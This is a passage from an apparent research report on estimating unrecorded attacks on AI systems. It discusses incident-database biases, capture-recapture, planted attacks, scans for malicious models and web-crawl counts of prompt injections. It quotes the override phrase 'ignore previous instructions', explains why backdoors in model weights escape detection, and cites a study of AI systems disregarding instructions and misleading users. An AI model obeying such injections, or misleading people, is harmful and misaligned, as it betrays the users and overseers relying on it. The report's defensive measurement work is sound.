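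The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. Its 123 named contributors supplied 84% of submissions, an average of 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors supplied the other 934. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 96 named contributors. By 2026 it had 1,460 incidents, almost twice as many, but only about a quarter more named contributors. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society. They may follow the news closely, but they seldom have access to a company's logs.

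With so few contributors, a change in one person's habits can alter the totals. Suppose that journalists report 200 prompt injections and 200 evasion attacks every year, and that contributors read and submit a tenth of each, so the database gains 20 entries of each kind. The next year, two contributors set up keyword alerts for prompt injection, which raises the proportion of those reports that contributors submit to 40%. The database now gains 80 prompt injections and 20 evasion attacks. The technique frequency of prompt injection rises from 50% to 80% and that of evasion falls to 20%, although attackers' behaviour has not changed.

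Interest in a type of attack usually affects the earlier stages too. Security companies build tools to detect a widely discussed attack, investigators think of it sooner when something goes wrong, and victims may be less embarrassed to admit it. If each of the four chances rose by half, the number of records would increase about fivefold even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

The organisations that support a catalogue can influence its contents in a similar way. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) started its Secure AI project in 2024 so that its members could help expand ATLAS. It thanks 16 organisations, five of them banks, for contributing to the phase that ended with the April updates. Their help probably makes the catalogue more useful to companies with similar systems, but it may also draw more attention to attacks on chatbots and identity checks than to attacks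 on, for example, farm machinery.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out. This holds only while the bias stays constant, and a surge of interest changes it. An analyst can look for such a surge in the AI Incident Database's published data on its own reports, which include a calendar of submissions by contributor and the delay between each incident and its first report. If a sudden rise in prompt injections comes from one or two contributors, or consists mostly of attacks from earlier years, more thorough collection is a more likely explanation than an increase in attacks.

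The delay can also create a false decline. If half of a year's attacks become public only after the year ends, a count made on 31 December will contain at most half of the year's eventual entries. The most recent year will then look quieter than the one before it, even if attackers were just as active.

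## How much conventional cybersecurity records miss

Records of attacks on conventional computer systems go back much further than records of attacks on AI, and researchers have measured some of what the older records omit. ATT&CK, MITRE's main catalogue for conventional cybersecurity and the model for ATLAS, lists the techniques intruders use. Its editors draw largely on published threat reports, in which security companies and others describe intrusions they have investigated.

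MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* names five biases in these reports. The examples in the table are invented.

| Bias | What MITRE means by it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New techniques, or old ones in the hands of new attackers, get more coverage than routine ones | An analyst writes up a new way to hide malware but not the hundredth use of a stolen password |
| Visibility | Each organisation can see some techniques and not others | A company that monitors laptops sees a malicious program start but misses an intruder on the office router |
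| Producer | Some organisations publish far more than others, and their customers may not be typical | A company that protects banks publishes 50 reports a year, and one that protects hospitals publishes two |
| Victim | Some kinds of victim are more likely to report an attack or appear in someone else's report | A large manufacturer announces a breach, while a small charity tells nobody |
| Availability | Authors more often include techniques that come easily to mind | An analyst lists the phishing email but forgets that the intruder also looked up the names of user accounts |

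Visibility bias is a form of detection bias, while novelty, producer and victim bias mostly affect what people decide to publish. Availability bias can distort the record even when every attack gets a report. If an intruder uses 12 techniques and the analyst lists eight, the four omitted techniques look rarer than they are. The same can happen in ATLAS when an editor works from a published account that leaves out some steps.

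MITRE warns that using threat reports as raw data on how common each attack technique is "might give deceiving answers", particularly for defenders setting priorities. It still regards the reports as the foundation of ATT&CK, because they show what attackers do and how.

### Counting sightings instead of reports

To correct for these biases, MITRE asked organisations to submit sightings, which are records of techniques or malicious software they had encountered. It distinguished three kinds. In a direct sighting of a technique, monitoring software records the attacker's activity, such as using Mimikatz to extract passwords from a Windows computer. In a direct sighting of software, a security product finds or blocks Mimikatz, but nobody knows what the attacker did or would have done with it. In an indirect sighting, an organisation only receives the tool's hash from someone else, which is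 weaker evidence still. MITRE planned to keep the pilot data to itself under a non-disclosure agreement.

In a later, larger round of the project, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense analysed more than a million security events over 26 months, according to its *Introduction*, with partners including Fortinet, Verizon Business, JPMorgan Chase and HCA Healthcare. Manufacturing had twice as many sightings as any other sector, according to the Center's *Key Results*. This surprised the Center, which had expected either a more even spread or a lead for one of the sectors that threat reports usually cover. Threat reports may have covered manufacturers too little, or the contributors may have had many manufacturers among their customers. Choosing between these explanations would require data on each sector's exposure, such as the number of computers the contributors monitored there.

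Sightings reduce the biases from choosing what to write about, because a program logs the hundredth stolen password just as it logged the first, but they do not remove visibility bias. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that its data cover only detected events, so a change in how often a technique appears may reflect better detection more than a change in what attackers do.

Automatic collection also introduces errors. Machines generated most of the events, and nobody checked them by hand. Suppose administrators run a command a million times a month for legitimate reasons, and attackers run it 100 times. A tool that flags 90% of the malicious uses and 0.1% of the legitimate ones will record 90 real sightings and 1,000 false ones. Suppose attackers also use another technique 500 times a month, and it has no legitimate use. If the tool again catches 90%, it will record 450 sightings.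 The technique will look less than half as common as the command, although attackers use it five times as often.

Analysts also have to decide which technique an event illustrates. If an intruder logs in with a stolen account and runs a program through PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, one analyst may record only the scripting and another only the stolen account. The Center recommends recording both. The categories also change. Timestomp (falsifying the dates on files) was among the 15 most common techniques in the data until MITRE merged it into a broader one.

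### Techniques that nobody mentions

The Cyentia Institute's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, a joint study with the security company Tidal Cyber, compared 22 public sources of ATT&CK statistics from 2022 and 2023. In the ATT&CK catalogue, 36% of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of techniques, did not appear in any of the sources.

Some of the missing techniques may have been out of use, since an attacker needs only one technique that works and ATT&CK keeps techniques that attackers have largely abandoned. But two years is a short period. Splunk's *Macro-ATT&CK 2024* (2024) collected more than 2,400 observations over five years and had at least one for almost every technique. This suggests that attackers had used most of the catalogue at some point, although a single observation from 2020 would not show that a technique was still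 in use in 2023.

Other techniques were probably in use but hard to see. The Cyentia Institute found that the sources reported little about the stages before an intrusion, when attackers study their targets and prepare their tools. Attackers still do this work, but they do much of it on their own computers, where victims cannot observe it. Companies that manage security for customers or respond to incidents also reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated monitoring or public information. Close investigation seems to reveal techniques that sensors miss, although the gap could be partly due to the other sources publishing only their most common techniques.

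Coarse labelling is the most likely reason for most of the missing sub-techniques. ATT&CK divides phishing into sub-techniques by method, such as attachments or links. A source that labels them all "phishing" records the technique but no sub-technique, even though every phishing attack must have taken some particular form. The Cyentia Institute notes that most sources give a total for each technique without linking it to the attacker's purpose. Valid Accounts, the use of genuine login details, appears under four different purposes in ATT&CK, so a planner who reads that it is common does not know when in an attack to expect it.

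The right response depends on why a technique is missing from every source. A planner can give less attention to a technique that attackers have abandoned, but may need to give more to one that defenders cannot see. If the labels are too coarse, the planner has to go back to the original accounts. The absence alone does not show which explanation is correct, and the same is true of ATLAS techniques that have no incident.

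Splunk's *Zoom. Enhance!* compared two groups of sources, which it labels public and private, and found that their frequencies for the top techniques differed by only 7.5% on average. A technique that many sources rank highly is therefore probably common. But agreement between sources is much weaker evidence about rare techniques, because sources that use similar sensors tend to miss the same attacks.

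### Victims who cannot pay

Security companies publish threat reports partly to attract customers. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay's *A tale of two cybers* examined whether this leads them to neglect attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, who can seldom afford their services. The paper identified three features that make an attack more likely to appear in a public report: an unusual method, a high-profile victim and a high-profile attacker. It drew on public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at a prominent company.

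Researchers collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres, and classified each by its victims, locations and suspected attackers. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. Such a threat was the main subject of 22 reports, a secondary subject of 30, and a passing mention in the other 30.

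Maschmeyer and his co-authors count this low share as support for their hypothesis, but it would be accurate if about 13% of targeted attacks were aimed at civil society. Their comparison of suspected attackers is more informative. Of the 40 commercial reports that attributed an attack on civil society to a state, 35 named China, Russia or Iran. In the independent reports, those three countries accounted for six of 17 attributions, and the rest were to governments such as Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. The independent centres are also biased, since they choose to study civil society, so their reports cannot establish the true proportions, but they do show that commercial reports left out real attacks.

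The best evidence comes from many reports on one attacker, APT28, a group that US prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. APT28 appears in 57 of the commercial reports, of which 15 mention civil society and only two give it priority. Yet the security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one APT28 phishing campaign belonged to civil society, and the independent Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found 21% in another. A report covering a whole campaign like these would normally have had civil society targets to mention. Some of the 57 reports may have covered narrower operations, so the comparison does not give an exact rate of omission.

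Two smaller cases suggest how the omissions happen. Citizen Lab described a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists that it estimated had cost about $1,000 to run, and no commercial report covered it. Six months after Citizen Lab published its findings, the company Recorded Future reported on the same attacker, whose methods had by then become more sophisticated. Trend Micro described the group Tropic Trooper as targeting government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries. The technical appendix to its report listed a domain containing "tibetnews", but the report did not discuss what that implied about the victims. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, so the study partly measures other organisations against his own, but readers can check the public dataset.

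The total number of missing attacks is unknown. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that the public reports cannot be compared with a more objective dataset because none exists.

### How long attacks stay hidden

A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed, so defenders have no fix for the flaw and usually no way to recognise the attack. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) found a way to detect such attacks afterwards. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched an archive of files downloaded on 11 million real computers to see whether any of the malicious files had appeared before the flaw they exploited became public.

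For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a group that develops them. The security company Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the dwell time, or how long an intruder was in a victim's systems before anyone noticed, for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025.

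| Source | What it timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | From the first known malicious file to public disclosure of the flaw | Median 8 months, mean 312 days, range 19 days to 30 months |
| Ablon and Bogart | From a researcher's discovery of a flaw until it became public | Mean 6.9 years; a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5 |
| Mandiant | From an intruder's entry to its discovery | Median 14 days, up from 11 in 2024; 122 days for espionage |

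Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been exploited that early. Symantec, the company that collected the archive, had counted 43 flaws used in zero-day attacks from 2008 to 2011. Since only seven of the 18 were already known, the search missed at least 36 of Symantec's 43. One likely reason is that the archive held only program files, and only from users who had agreed to share their data. The search also could not find any attack on a flaw that was still secret in 2012.

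After a flaw was disclosed, the number of attacks on it rose by a factor of between two and 100,000. A record of attacks on such flaws will therefore consist mostly of copycat attacks made after disclosure, with only a tiny share from the better-informed attackers who used the flaws earlier and more quietly.

More than half of the exploits in the RAND data were still unknown to the public, but the data do not show how often anyone used any of the exploits in an attack. Ablon and Bogart give a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years for the average life of an exploit. This range can apply only to the average, although they describe it as the likely life of any given exploit. Half of all exploits last less than 1.5 years or more than 9.5. All of the data came from one group, and Ablon and Bogart advise against applying the results to collections that differ from that group's.

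They also estimated how often other people find and disclose the same flaw. This happened to 5.7% of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, and to 40% over the full 14 years. Any estimate of the proportion of secret flaws that become public therefore needs to state the period it covers.

In a later study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues examined 233 flaws, most of which attackers were known to have exploited. They had less information than earlier researchers and could seldom find out when a flaw had first entered the software, so they used the date of the last major update before the flaw was discovered. Microsoft products accounted for 97 of the 233 flaws, which Tierney and colleagues think may reflect the company's many users and thorough tracking as well as the number of flaws in its products.

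Mandiant's median of two weeks is short compared with the other figures, partly because many criminals want their victims to notice them. In 2025, victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, an outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, where the attacker demands a payment, the attacker told them in 44%. Spies have no such reason to announce themselves, which helps to explain why the median for espionage was almost nine times as long.

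Dwell time can also be measured only for intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose investigators eventually find 60 of every 100 intrusions, and the median time to discovery for those 60 is 14 days. They would have found only 30 of the 100 within two weeks. The published median could still be 14 days if they eventually found 90 of the 100, or only ten.

### What carries over to AI systems

The reporting biases in conventional cybersecurity probably carry over almost unchanged to records of attacks on AI systems, because security companies also disclosed many of the incidents in ATLAS. These companies have the same reasons to prefer new techniques and famous targets, so they are unlikely to report an old technique used against a small organisation's model.

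The median for espionage is a better guide to model poisoning than the overall median. A criminal who encrypts a company's files has to make contact to collect the ransom, but someone who has poisoned a model usually benefits only while nobody knows. Even the espionage median may be too short, because most spies have to keep sending commands or collecting data, which gives defenders repeated chances to notice them, while a poisoner can finish the work before training begins and never touch the system again.

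The biggest difference is what investigators can search later. Bilge and Dumitras could find earlier attacks because a malicious program is a file with a fixed hash, and the archive recorded when each file appeared. Attackers also used the same files against several victims, so discovering one attack exposed others. This method would work for the malware that attackers hid in models on Hugging Face. It could also work for prompt injection if a company stored everything its assistant read, since searching for the wording of one injection might reveal earlier uses.

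Poisoning is harder to trace this way. If a developer has kept the training data and somebody identifies a poisoned document, a program can quickly search for others like it. But if only the trained model remains, there is no poisoned file to match. The weights combine the effects of all the training data and carry no dates. A backdoor in them can be very hard to find, even for someone looking for it. Further training may also have changed the weights since the attack, or the developer may have deleted the old version.

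A company could look for past evasion attacks by running a better detector over its old inputs, if it had kept them. If its camera system stored only conclusions and not images, it would have nothing to recheck.

Conventional attacks do not always leave searchable records either. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes attackers who install malware in the memory of routers and similar devices, which have little storage and cannot run the usual security tools. Intrusions with one such program, BRICKSTORM, lasted an average of 393 days, but a standard policy is to keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how an intrusion began has usually gone by the time anyone discovers it. An AI developer that archived its training data, its inputs and every version of its models might be better placed to investigate an old attack than the owner of one of these routers.

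It would be a mistake to use a multiplier from conventional security to estimate how many attacks on AI systems go unrecorded. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 zero-day flaws where the public record had contained seven, a ratio of about 2.6. That ratio would suggest about five poisoning incidents in all, given the two in ATLAS. But it was too low even for zero-day attacks, since the search missed most of the cases Symantec already knew about, and it came from an archive that still held evidence of old attacks. Poisoning may leave far less evidence, in which case the right multiplier could be much larger. It could also be close to one if few attackers have tried poisoning.

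## Estimating the attacks that were never recorded

Analysts cannot reliably scale up the number of recorded attacks with a multiplier from conventional security, so they have to estimate the missing attacks from evidence about AI systems themselves. They can compare overlapping lists of incidents, plant their own attacks, search for unreported attacks, or question organisations in confidence. All four methods can help account for attacks missing from the public record, but none works well for attacks that leave no noticeable sign.

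### Overlap between lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. The method is called capture-recapture, and it also works with lists. Suppose one catalogue has 40 attacks from a given year, another has 30, and 20 attacks appear in both. The first catalogue then includes two-thirds of the cases in the second. If it also includes two-thirds of all attacks, there were 60 attacks in total. In general,

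N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of cases in both, and N is the estimated total. The two catalogues contain 50 different attacks between them, so the estimate implies that ten more are in neither. Chance alone would allow a total of anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The formula works only if both lists cover the same kinds of attack over the same period and the analyst matches their entries correctly. Being on one list must also not make an attack more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor don't meet this condition because both depend on news reports. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

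When two lists of attacks rely on the same sources, the estimated total tends to be too low. Suppose 100 attacks took place. Two independent lists of 40 and 30 would share about 12 cases, and multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of shared cases would correctly give 100. If the editors of both lists read the same newspapers, the lists might share 20 cases, and the estimate would fall to 60. If the longer list included every case in the shorter one, the estimate would be 40, which would imply that the longer list was complete.

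The estimate can be too low even when the editors work independently, because some attacks are easier to find than others. Suppose 100 conspicuous attacks each have a 50% chance of entering each list, while 100 quiet attacks each have a 5% chance. Each list would have about 55 cases, about 25 of them shared, and the estimate would be about 120 instead of 200. Estimating the two kinds separately would usually fail for the quiet attacks, because each list would contain only about five of them, and in 78% of years the lists would share none, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

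If the quiet attacks could not be detected, both lists would contain only conspicuous ones, and the estimate would be about 100 whether attackers had carried out 100 quiet attacks or 100,000.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method against a known true count. The test system replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, and a separate ledger counted every action. Two activity logs recorded the actions as they happened, but Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that forwarded both logs, so they lost many of the same entries. A third source was the system's final state, which showed many of the changes the agents had made.

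Theodoro excluded 23 runs with technical faults. In the remaining 277, comparing the logs with the final state gave a 95% interval that contained the true count in 269 runs. Comparing the two logs only with each other gave an interval that contained the true count in 10 runs, and these estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Comparing two news-based databases has much the same problem, because both miss the same unreported attacks.

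Some failures could not be detected from the estimate itself. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose the kinds of action that the final state could not show. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. The share also fell, to 40% in one of two test environments, when Theodoro matched log entries by what each action did instead of by an exact identifier, because different actions with the same effect were treated as one. Attack catalogues have no common identifier, so an analyst could easily mistake two similar frauds against one company for the same case.

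Theodoro's review of related work includes uses of capture-recapture on security audits and labelling errors, but no estimate of the number of AI incidents. Published totals are not enough to make one, because the estimate also depends on how many incidents the databases share. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that in May 2024 the AI Incident Database had 657 incidents and AIAAIC, another public database, had 905. The capture-recapture formula would give about 1,490 incidents if they shared 400, and about 990 if they shared 600. Neither figure would be a count of attacks, because both databases cover AI harms in general and AIAAIC also includes controversies.

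A news database would be more useful alongside a source that does not depend on journalists, such as insurers' claims files. The analyst would also have to account for the size of each case, since one entry can cover 180 fraudulent claims. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a similar problem by using several reporting systems to estimate both the number of incidents and the total number of deaths.

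### Planted attacks

An organisation can measure its own detection probability by having testers plant attacks without warning the defenders, then dividing the number found by the number planted. If the testers also wait to see whether staff conclude that the cause was deliberate, they can measure recognition. This method can't measure disclosure, because a company would not publicly announce an attack that turned out to be a test.

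Suppose the defenders find four of 50 planted attacks. The estimated detection probability is 8%, with an exact 95% interval of about 2% to 19%. If they also detected eight real attacks of the same kind during the test, the estimate would be 8 ÷ 0.08, or 100 real attacks, with a range of about 42 to 360. If they had found 40 of 500 planted attacks instead, the interval would narrow to about 6% to 11%, and the range for real attacks to about 75 to 140. If they had found none of the 50, the detection probability could be zero, and the test would set no upper limit on the number of real attacks.

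This assumes that real attacks are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may well be harder to find. Testers often copy published techniques, which the defenders have probably studied. A determined attacker can run popular scanners on a malicious file before releasing it and keep changing the file until it passes.

Scanners for malicious AI models seem to perform worse outside test collections. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran several scanners on 84 files from a research collection and on 41 malicious models that their own tool had found on Hugging Face. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its checks, caught 94% of the research files but only 56% of the models from the site. ModelScan caught 89% and 29%. The 41 models exclude any malicious uploads that Ali and Case's tool missed, so they are not a random sample. Still, a tester who planted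 files from the research collection would probably have overestimated how well either scanner worked in practice.

Planted attacks can also be harder to find than real ones. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs a model and monitors the computer for harmful behaviour. It caught 47 of the 84 research files. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran but did nothing malicious, and 16 of these only printed text. Researchers have good reasons to make their examples harmless, but a detector that looks for harm will then miss them. In a fair test, the planted attacks have to imitate whatever feature of a real attack the detector responds to.

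The result also applies only to the defenders tested. A bank that pays for planted attacks probably monitors its models more closely than most companies do, so its detection probability would be a poor guide to theirs.

### Searching model repositories

Researchers can also search for attacks instead of waiting for victims to report them. The simplest estimate of the attack rate is the number of confirmed attacks divided by the number of items searched. This estimate is accurate only if the researchers remove false alarms and know what share of real attacks their search would find.

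Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public repositories between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. That is about one in 2,600 Hugging Face models, but Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, or one in 52,500. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. It was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they found it. They continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, including two more pieces of real-world malware.

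To find out what ModelShield had missed, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models. These scanners flagged 565 models, but human inspection found that only eight were malicious. ModelShield had found five of the eight. If it found the same share of all malicious models, the 41 it found would imply a total of about 66. Because this estimate is based on only eight models, its 95% interval runs from about 45 to 167, and the interval doesn't account for models that every scanner missed.

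The choice of scanner can change the result more than the choice of sample. ModelScan alone would have found 12 of the 41 models, while another scanner, ModelAudit, would have found 38. The result also depends on which labels are counted. *DITTO* (2026) reports the results of Hugging Face's own scans of 8,859 model files from popular new repositories, which labelled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Counting only the "unsafe" files gives a rate of 0.2% and including "caution" gives 34%, but neither is a rate of confirmed attacks.

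These scans look for malicious code that runs when somebody loads or uses a model, but not for backdoors in the model's weights, which have to be found with the less reliable methods described earlier. ModelShield can also miss code that runs only on a particular input or date.

### Searching the web for prompt injections

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for hidden or visible instructions to AI systems. They searched the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 as prompt injections. The other 57% were false positives, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The confirmed cases were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million addresses, but these pages belonged to only 285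 hosts.

Many of the people who wrote these instructions were trying to protect their own content. Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387, and classified them by purpose, sometimes assigning more than one purpose to a case. They found 4,093 attempts to stop AI systems from reusing content and 3,096 attempts to expose bots. Only 13 injections were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. The largest group, 8,894 cases, was meant to disrupt AI systems, often by making them produce nonsense. A count of prompt injections could therefore be large even if hardly anyone was trying to steal data.

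Most of the injections probably fail. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 language models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats, and the models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). An AI agent with other tasks and tools might behave differently.

A crawl also counts the injections present at one time, whereas a base rate requires the number of new attacks in a period. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. An analyst who treated every injection in each annual crawl as a new attack would count many of them more than once.

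Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of the same archive using pattern matching, a language model and human reviewers. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were unsophisticated, and few attempted data theft. Google does not give the counts behind the 32% increase or say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive, whose monthly editions vary from two to three billion pages.

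Comparing the two searches would not produce a good capture-recapture estimate. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, so both searches miss any injections there. Both also started from known phrases, which favours obvious attacks over unusually worded ones. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because it excludes injections in images and instructions that a site shows only to particular AI agents.

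### Decoys and public posts

Security researchers also set up decoy services, known as honeypots, and record who attacks them. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Over 84 days, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the interactions only requested information about the service or its models. The rest included attempts to read password files, install cryptocurrency miners and create altered models under the names of legitimate ones.

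The total includes more than attacks, because legitimate companies also scan the internet. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all interactions. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, by the security company GreyNoise, describes a similar experiment that recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026. A session can include many requests, and GreyNoise calls the sessions attacks, whereas Elzer and colleagues warn against assuming that traffic is malicious. Comparing the two totals therefore provides little evidence of whether attacks increased.

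Decoys have a major advantage for calculating a base rate because the researchers know the exposure exactly. Elzer and colleagues kept four servers online for 84 days, and each received an average of about 870 interactions a day. That rate applies to unprotected servers that anyone can reach. An attacker who wanted to deceive a particular bank's fraud detector would have no reason to contact an unadvertised decoy at a university. The decoys had no training process, so nobody could poison their training data. Elzer and colleagues also observed no prompt injections hidden in documents or web pages.

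Public posts are another possible source. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations shared on X and identified 698 incidents in which AI systems had disregarded instructions, misled users or behaved in related ways. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the study period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose 1.7-fold, so growing discussion alone probably did not explain the increase. These incidents were not attacks, but a similar search could find prompt injections that users had noticed and posted without reporting them to an incident database. It would still miss injections that users did not notice, such as one that produced a believable answer.

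The main kinds of search can find the following techniques.

| Search | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning model repositories | Malicious code in public model files | Backdoors in weights; models that companies exchange privately |
| Crawling the web | Prompt injections in the text and code of public pages | Prompt injections in emails, private documents and images |
| Running decoys | Attacks on exposed servers; instructions sent directly to a model | Poisoned training data; attacks on a chosen organisation |

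None of these methods can find a successful evasion attack on someone else's classifier. The altered image or malware file may never appear in public, and only the classifier's owner has the log of how it was classified.

### Asking organisations in confidence

A confidential survey can uncover attacks that victims recognised but never made public. Researchers need a list of organisations to ask, clear definitions of each attack and a promise not to identify anyone. They can then calculate the share of responding organisations that report an attack. A catalogue cannot provide this rate because nobody knows the size of the population of organisations its cases came from.

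Researchers can also ask survey respondents whether each attack became public. Suppose 40 organisations report that they recognised a poisoning attack, but only two disclosed it. The estimated chance of disclosure, r_k in the first section's formula, is then 5%. An analyst could use this figure to interpret later public cases if they came from similar organisations.

The main risk is that victims may be more or less willing to answer a survey than other organisations. Suppose researchers contact 1,000 organisations, 50 of which have recognised a poisoning attack. If 60% of those victims reply but only 30% of the others do, the survey will have 315 answers, 30 of them from victims, and the apparent rate will be 9.5%, almost twice the true 5%. If legal advice made victims less likely than others to reply, the rate would be too low. Respondents can also misunderstand the question, especially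 if they use "poisoning" for any problem with their data.

Even a confidential survey misses attacks that nobody noticed. If poisoning attacks had hit 500 of the 1,000 organisations and only one victim in ten had found out, 50 organisations would know about an attack. The same number would know if only 50 had been hit and all of them had found out. The researchers could distinguish these cases by planting test attacks at some of the organisations that answered and estimating the probability of detection. The estimate would apply to the same population, but only for attacks that resembled the planted ones.

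### Weighting the records

If analysts can estimate every stage, they can correct a catalogue by dividing the number of records of each kind by its inclusion probability:

estimated attacks of kind k = recorded cases of kind k ÷ p_k

In the invented example from the first section, 50 records of prompt injection at an inclusion probability of 5% imply 1,000 attacks, and one record of poisoning at 0.5% implies 200. Both answers are correct because the example supplies the probabilities. In practice an analyst has to estimate them, and an error matters more when the probability is small. If the true probability for poisoning were 0.1%, the single record would imply 1,000 attacks instead of 200. The same error of 0.4 percentage points for prompt injection, from 5% to 4.6%, would raise that estimate only from 1,000 to about 1,090.

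A mistake of this size is easy to make, because an analyst who overestimated each of the four probabilities by 50% would be off by a factor of about five.

Weighting cannot correct for attacks that left no records, because zero divided by any positive probability is still zero. It also cannot recover details that a catalogue never counted. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures and attacks involving AI agents, enters a malware campaign once regardless of how many victims it had, so dividing its entries by an inclusion probability would at best estimate the number of campaigns. The registry states that none of its counts estimates how common such events are.

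Even if the probability of an attack being recorded were known exactly, one record would not narrow the estimate much. At 0.5%, a single recorded poisoning is compatible with about five to 1,100 attacks at the 95% confidence level, because the number of records varies by chance. If the probability could also be as low as 0.1%, the upper end rises to about 5,600. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range from five to 5,600 spans a factor of about 1,100, so by their rule an analyst should not estimate the number of poisonings, even though the same catalogue might support a reasonable estimate for prompt injection.

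## Whether few recorded attacks mean few attacks

The incidents in version 5.1.0 of ATLAS include only two poisonings, no backdoors and no reported evasion by an optimisation algorithm. Attackers may seldom use the more sophisticated methods because simpler ones work, or they may use them regularly without anyone noticing. Both explanations could also be partly right, with attackers carrying out few such attacks and victims missing most of them.

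### Cheaper ways to attack

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013), of Microsoft Research, try to explain a similar gap. Most internet users ignored most security advice, yet fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a year. Florêncio and Herley argue that a criminal who attacks people in bulk needs to make a profit on average. In simplified form, their calculation is

expected profit = (1 − f) × (total over all users of success chance × gain) − cost

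where f is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud. An attack can lose money even if some users would be easy and lucrative victims, because the criminal cannot tell in advance who they are. Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password. If a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%, the attack opens one account in a million. If 100 criminals have the same idea, they all have to share that account.

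Criminals may never use a profitable attack if they have a better one. Researchers found a way to make European payment terminals accept a card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals had no need for it, because the same terminals accepted American cards that lacked PIN protection.

The argument applies easily to AI systems. Five of the 11 ATLAS incidents involved ordinary security failures such as stolen credentials, and many of the 32 incidents that Grosse and colleagues collected had similar causes. Attackers have plenty of such openings. By June 2025, according to Bieringer and colleagues, the reporting platform huntr had more than 1,500 entries on security flaws. Fraudsters can often get past an automated check with a wig or a blurred logo.

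Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned part of a large dataset for only $60, but an attacker who wants to make money from poisoning needs several more things to go right, more than a thief with a stolen password does. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a worthwhile target trains on the poisoned data, a 30% chance that the backdoor survives later training, and a 10% chance that the attacker can then reach the finished product and profit from it. The overall chance of success is 0.3%, so a success would have to bring in $20,000 to recover the $60 on average. If the attacker's time raised the cost to $6,000, a success would have to bring in $2 million.

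Florêncio and Herley had good reason to believe in the absence they were explaining, because people tend to notice when money disappears from their accounts. Nobody has equally good evidence that poisoning is absent, so their reasoning can explain why poisoning would be rare but cannot establish that it is.

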